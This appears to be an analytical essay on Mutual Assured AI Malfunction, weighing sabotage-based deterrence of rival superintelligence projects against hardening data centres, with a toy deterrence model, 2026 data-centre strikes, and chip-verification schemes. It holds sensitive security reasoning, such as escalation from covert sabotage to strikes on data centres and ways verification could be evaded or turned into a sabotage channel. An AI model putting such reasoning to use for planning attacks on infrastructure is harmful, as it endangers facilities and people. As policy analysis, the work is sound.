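*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this case about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it might develop new weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear forces no longer deterred it. The rivals couldn't rely on promises of good behaviour, so they would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. In the resulting standoff, which Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt.

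Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but under MAIM states would threaten to stop a rival's AI project in advance rather than retaliate after an attack. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities, and the targeted state could back down at each step.

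This deterrence depends on sites staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that sites are vulnerable now because the largest data centers are too big and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

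*Superintelligence Strategy* compares fortifying AI sites to missile defence. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A country that could shoot down its enemy's missiles might attack without fear of retaliation, so such defences could make war more likely. States might similarly agree not to fortify AI sites. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the strategy also favours building data centres in rural areas, where a rival could strike them without killing civilians.

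*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a standoff based on threats of sabotage may arise by default, without states planning it, and that the threat alone could persuade states to police themselves.

### The case for defending them

The political scientist Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If so, no single moment would force a state to choose between attacking and submitting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would also watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and use hardening, active defence, dispersal and spare capacity to make its own sites difficult to destroy.

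Mazarr thinks MAIM misreads the Cold War. In his view, peace lasted because neither side could win by striking first, and both could retaliate after an attack. The bastions protected the Soviet ability to retaliate by keeping some missile submarines safe. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War. They want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

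Both sides therefore have a Cold War precedent, and which one fits better depends on what a defended AI site allows its owner to do. The site resembles a missile submarine if it only keeps its owner from falling behind, but it resembles missile defence if it lets the owner finish something that would leave everyone else helpless. Outsiders may not know which case applies, and the owner may not either.

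Weak security creates other dangers. A data centre that is vulnerable to sabotage by China is also vulnerable to Russia, criminal groups and terrorists, and its owner might blame the wrong one for an attack. An intruder who can alter the weights can often also copy them. A state that expects to lose its data centres has reason to rush to finish a model or to attack first. A state that trusts its defences can spend a week investigating whether a failed training run was caused by sabotage or a hardware fault.

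Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so they can't want every site to be poorly defended. One compromise is to give a site guards, vetted staff and a closed network while leaving it exposed to a great power's missiles. But the measures that stop thieves also stop covert sabotage and hacking, which are the mildest attacks available to a rival. If only missiles would work, the rival has to choose between doing nothing and committing an act of war.

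### Half-finished defences

A simple model shows why the two camps can both be right. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would stop the project. A state that expects an attack goes ahead if:

(1 − *s*) × gain from success > *s* × loss from being attacked

Its rival attacks if:

*s* × harm prevented > cost of attacking

Suppose the gain is 4, the loss 1, the harm prevented 10 and the cost of attacking 3 (all invented, in arbitrary units). The builder then holds back only if *s* is above 0.8, and the rival attacks an active project only if *s* is above 0.3.

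| Chance that an attack succeeds | Builder | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (weak defences) | Holds back | Has nothing to attack |
| 0.5 (moderate defences) | Goes ahead | Attacks |
| 0.2 (strong defences) | Goes ahead | Doesn't attack |

In this example, very weak and very strong defences both avoid an attack, and moderate ones are the most dangerous. But strong defences take years to build, so a site that starts out weak has to go through a period of moderate defence. A rival that sees the defences being built may decide to strike before they are finished. In the comments under an essay critical of MAIM, a reader defending the idea suggested that a state could threaten to attack a rival's large underground data center while it was still under construction.

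The middle range shrinks as the cost of attacking rises. At a cost of 9, the rival attacks only if *s* is above 0.9. The chance of escalation therefore matters as much as the strength of the defences.

### What the critics say, and the replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether vulnerability to sabotage deters at all. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it. Being attacked therefore leaves it little worse off than giving up, so the loss in the first formula is close to zero and the state goes ahead unless sabotage is almost certain to work.

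Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because it can steer that state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the state hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate, they argue, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". This last point is worrying, because a developer may harden a site for ordinary reasons, such as fear of thieves, and may keep foreign officials out for equally ordinary ones.

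**Unclear thresholds.** A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a rival may never see a single step large enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the threshold at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has seemed eager to test that limit.

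A foreign government would struggle to see that threshold being crossed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

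Rapid AI progress is harder to detect. Some critics fear that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. The second point is fair, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to attack.

**Escalation.** Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 American nuclear policy review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear response. Mazarr quotes Rehman and colleagues, who feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side constantly misreads the other. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed steps and regular talks would reduce it.

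**Dispersed computing.** Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers can move training elsewhere and rebuild what they lose. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, and notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, slowing but never stopping them. War games are weak evidence, and MIRI admits it had seen only a few.

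The reader who defended MAIM in the comments accepted that dispersal would weaken it, and suggested that states might agree to keep their computing power in a few places. A state that had just seen drones burn down someone else's data centers would probably be reluctant to agree to this. MIRI prefers thresholds that outsiders can observe much earlier, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Inspectors could check these more easily, but using them would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

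The replies are more convincing on thresholds than on dispersal. Governments live with vague red lines in other fields, but threatening to destroy a project isn't much use if it can resume from a checkpoint in another city.

### What the 2026 strikes do and don't show

The strikes in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia showed that states are willing to bomb data centers. When Clancy and Naugle (2026) began work on *AI Sovereignty* in January 2026, many such risks were still hypothetical. They now treat Iran's drone strikes as an example of how one state can reduce another's AI capability. Their model also includes electricity, water, data sets, chips and skilled workers as possible targets, so a state that heavily fortifies its buildings may redirect attacks to those instead.

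The strikes are much weaker evidence about MAIM. Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so they had accepted most of the consequences that would make a peacetime government hesitate. No public evidence suggests that any of them was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. Even Ukraine, which disabled AI supercomputers at Yandex, presented its strikes as retaliation.

Russia didn't use nuclear weapons after losing those computers. This is only slight evidence against the most extreme fears of escalation, because the two countries had already been bombing each other for years and Yandex was not close to building a superintelligence. Retaliation doesn't seem to have ended the attacks on data centers, which apparently continued into December.

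The UAE provides the best evidence on how states respond to vulnerability. After Iran's attacks, it reportedly began protecting its AI project better instead of giving it up. But the UAE was responding to a hostile neighbour in wartime, and Iran had not offered to spare the UAE's data centres in return for limits on AI.

### Why a known site is easier to trust

Mazarr lists hiding and concealing among his defensive measures, alongside hardening. These may be alternatives for an owner who fears only attack, but they have opposite effects on a nervous rival. Strong defences at a known site may worry a rival, but it can ask for an inspection, and the owner can let inspectors in to count the chips. The owner of a hidden site can't do this without revealing it, and if a spy finds the site, the rival will wonder how many others exist.

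Several proposals build on this difference. The simplest could start immediately. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could visit declared data centers, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Physical security makes this easier because a site with one guarded loading dock needs far fewer cameras than one with twenty unlocked doors.

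Inspectors can detect missing chips without checking every one. Suppose the owner declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If the inspectors choose 500 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. Sampling works much better for detecting secret training runs than for finding a single sabotaged chip, because a secret training run needs thousands of chips.

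*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. A registry would give each advanced chip a unique number and record its owners, and random audits would check the records. States that refused to take part could not import the chips. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each item on the main list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If factories made five million chips and inspectors could find only 4.9 million, they would know to look for the other 100,000, even if they had no hidden site in mind.

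Chips could also report their own location. A chip signs a reply to a trusted server, which measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

Greatest possible distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, because a cheat can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. However, anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can answer from somewhere else, and the 2025 attacks on attestation keys showed that this is a real danger.

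### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips doesn't show whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model. One way to prevent large training runs is to limit the data that can pass between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else.

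A link of 10 megabits per second could carry about 310,000 tokens of text per second, which is plenty for answering questions. Many such groups training a model together would have to exchange weight updates. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full update is 2 terabytes and would take 18.5 days to send. Even if engineers compressed it a hundredfold, sending it would take more than four hours, which is far too long for ordinary training.

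The SL5 draft limits outgoing data to prevent weight theft, so the same equipment might serve both the owner and the inspectors. But the draft's limit applies only to data leaving a whole Weight Enclave, and a large enclave could train a model without sending anything out. To rule out training, inspectors would need to limit the data leaving small groups of chips inside the enclave. These limits would suit a center like RAND's, which only runs finished models, but would make a training site useless.

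At sites that are allowed to train, inspectors could instead check how the chips' time was used. A site with 10,000 chips has about 7.3 million chip-hours a month. Suppose inspectors can confirm how the owner used all but 100,000 of them each month. The 54 days of Llama 3 training mentioned earlier took about 21 million chip-hours on 16,384 chips, so the owner would need more than 17 years to do that much work in the unexplained hours. Inspectors could check the owner's records by repeating a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results.

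A more ambitious proposal puts a sealed secure processor next to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips it may communicate with. Opening the enclosure would destroy the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Most of the other methods it covers need years of research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that government and industry jointly build a fully verifiable data center, which would show how well such methods work together.

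### Inspectors who can't spy or sabotage

A state can reasonably fear that a foreign intelligence service will use inspections to spy on it, because inspections give outsiders permission to enter. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

Ordinary visitor rules already solve part of the problem. Inspectors would never be alone in a Red Zone and would bring no phones or laptops. They would need to see serial numbers but not screens, and their cameras could point at the doors instead of the racks. They would still learn something about the layout, which could help an attacker, so the owner should change the site's schedule after each visit.

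The equipment is harder to trust. The owner worries that the inspectors' camera contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors worry that the owner will feed it false pictures. The inspectors could bring several identical devices and let the owner choose some at random to take apart. If one of ten devices contained a transmitter and the owner dismantled five, it would have a 50 per cent chance of finding it. Both sides could then seal the remaining devices, so that each would notice if the other opened them.

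Inspectors can also work with less information. Britain and Norway spent years developing a device for checking nuclear warheads that measures radiation but shows only a green or red light, because the full measurement could reveal the weapon's design. A device at a data center could similarly report only that the chip count is correct or that traffic stayed under the limit. If inspectors need to rerun a computing job, they could use a data center that both sides trust not to leak the code or data, though nobody has built one that would satisfy two rival great powers.

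The safest monitoring devices can observe but not interfere. A camera doesn't need to be connected to the site's network, and a traffic meter can send its readings out through a data diode. A sealed processor that controls a chip's connections is much riskier. A rival that found a flaw in it could switch off thousands of chips at once, and a saboteur could deliberately trigger the enclosures' self-destruction. An agreement meant to reassure both sides would then have given each a way to sabotage the other's data centers. Few owners would welcome that, though some supporters of MAIM might.

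### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk" (2026). At a meeting in Switzerland the following year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

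Talks between the United States and China resumed after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed to a new round on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Before the next summit, in September, the United States wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jakarta Post's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026). It also planned to complain that Chinese companies were copying American models. Stan (2026) also reports in *What the US-China AI talks are really about* that Washington intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks.

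On 25 September, after the summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Nothing made public by then showed that the two governments had discussed attacks on data centers. The reported agenda was about attacks by AI, although an AI-directed cyberattack could target a data center. The incident channel might help in such a case, for example if an American training site failed and Washington wanted to ask Beijing about it before retaliating.

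India and Pakistan have gone further, agreeing in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of the covered sites every January since 1992. A similar agreement for AI would be close to what Mazarr proposes, but it would protect only the data centers that each government was willing to name. Supporters of MAIM would also object that it gave up the threat their form of deterrence depends on.
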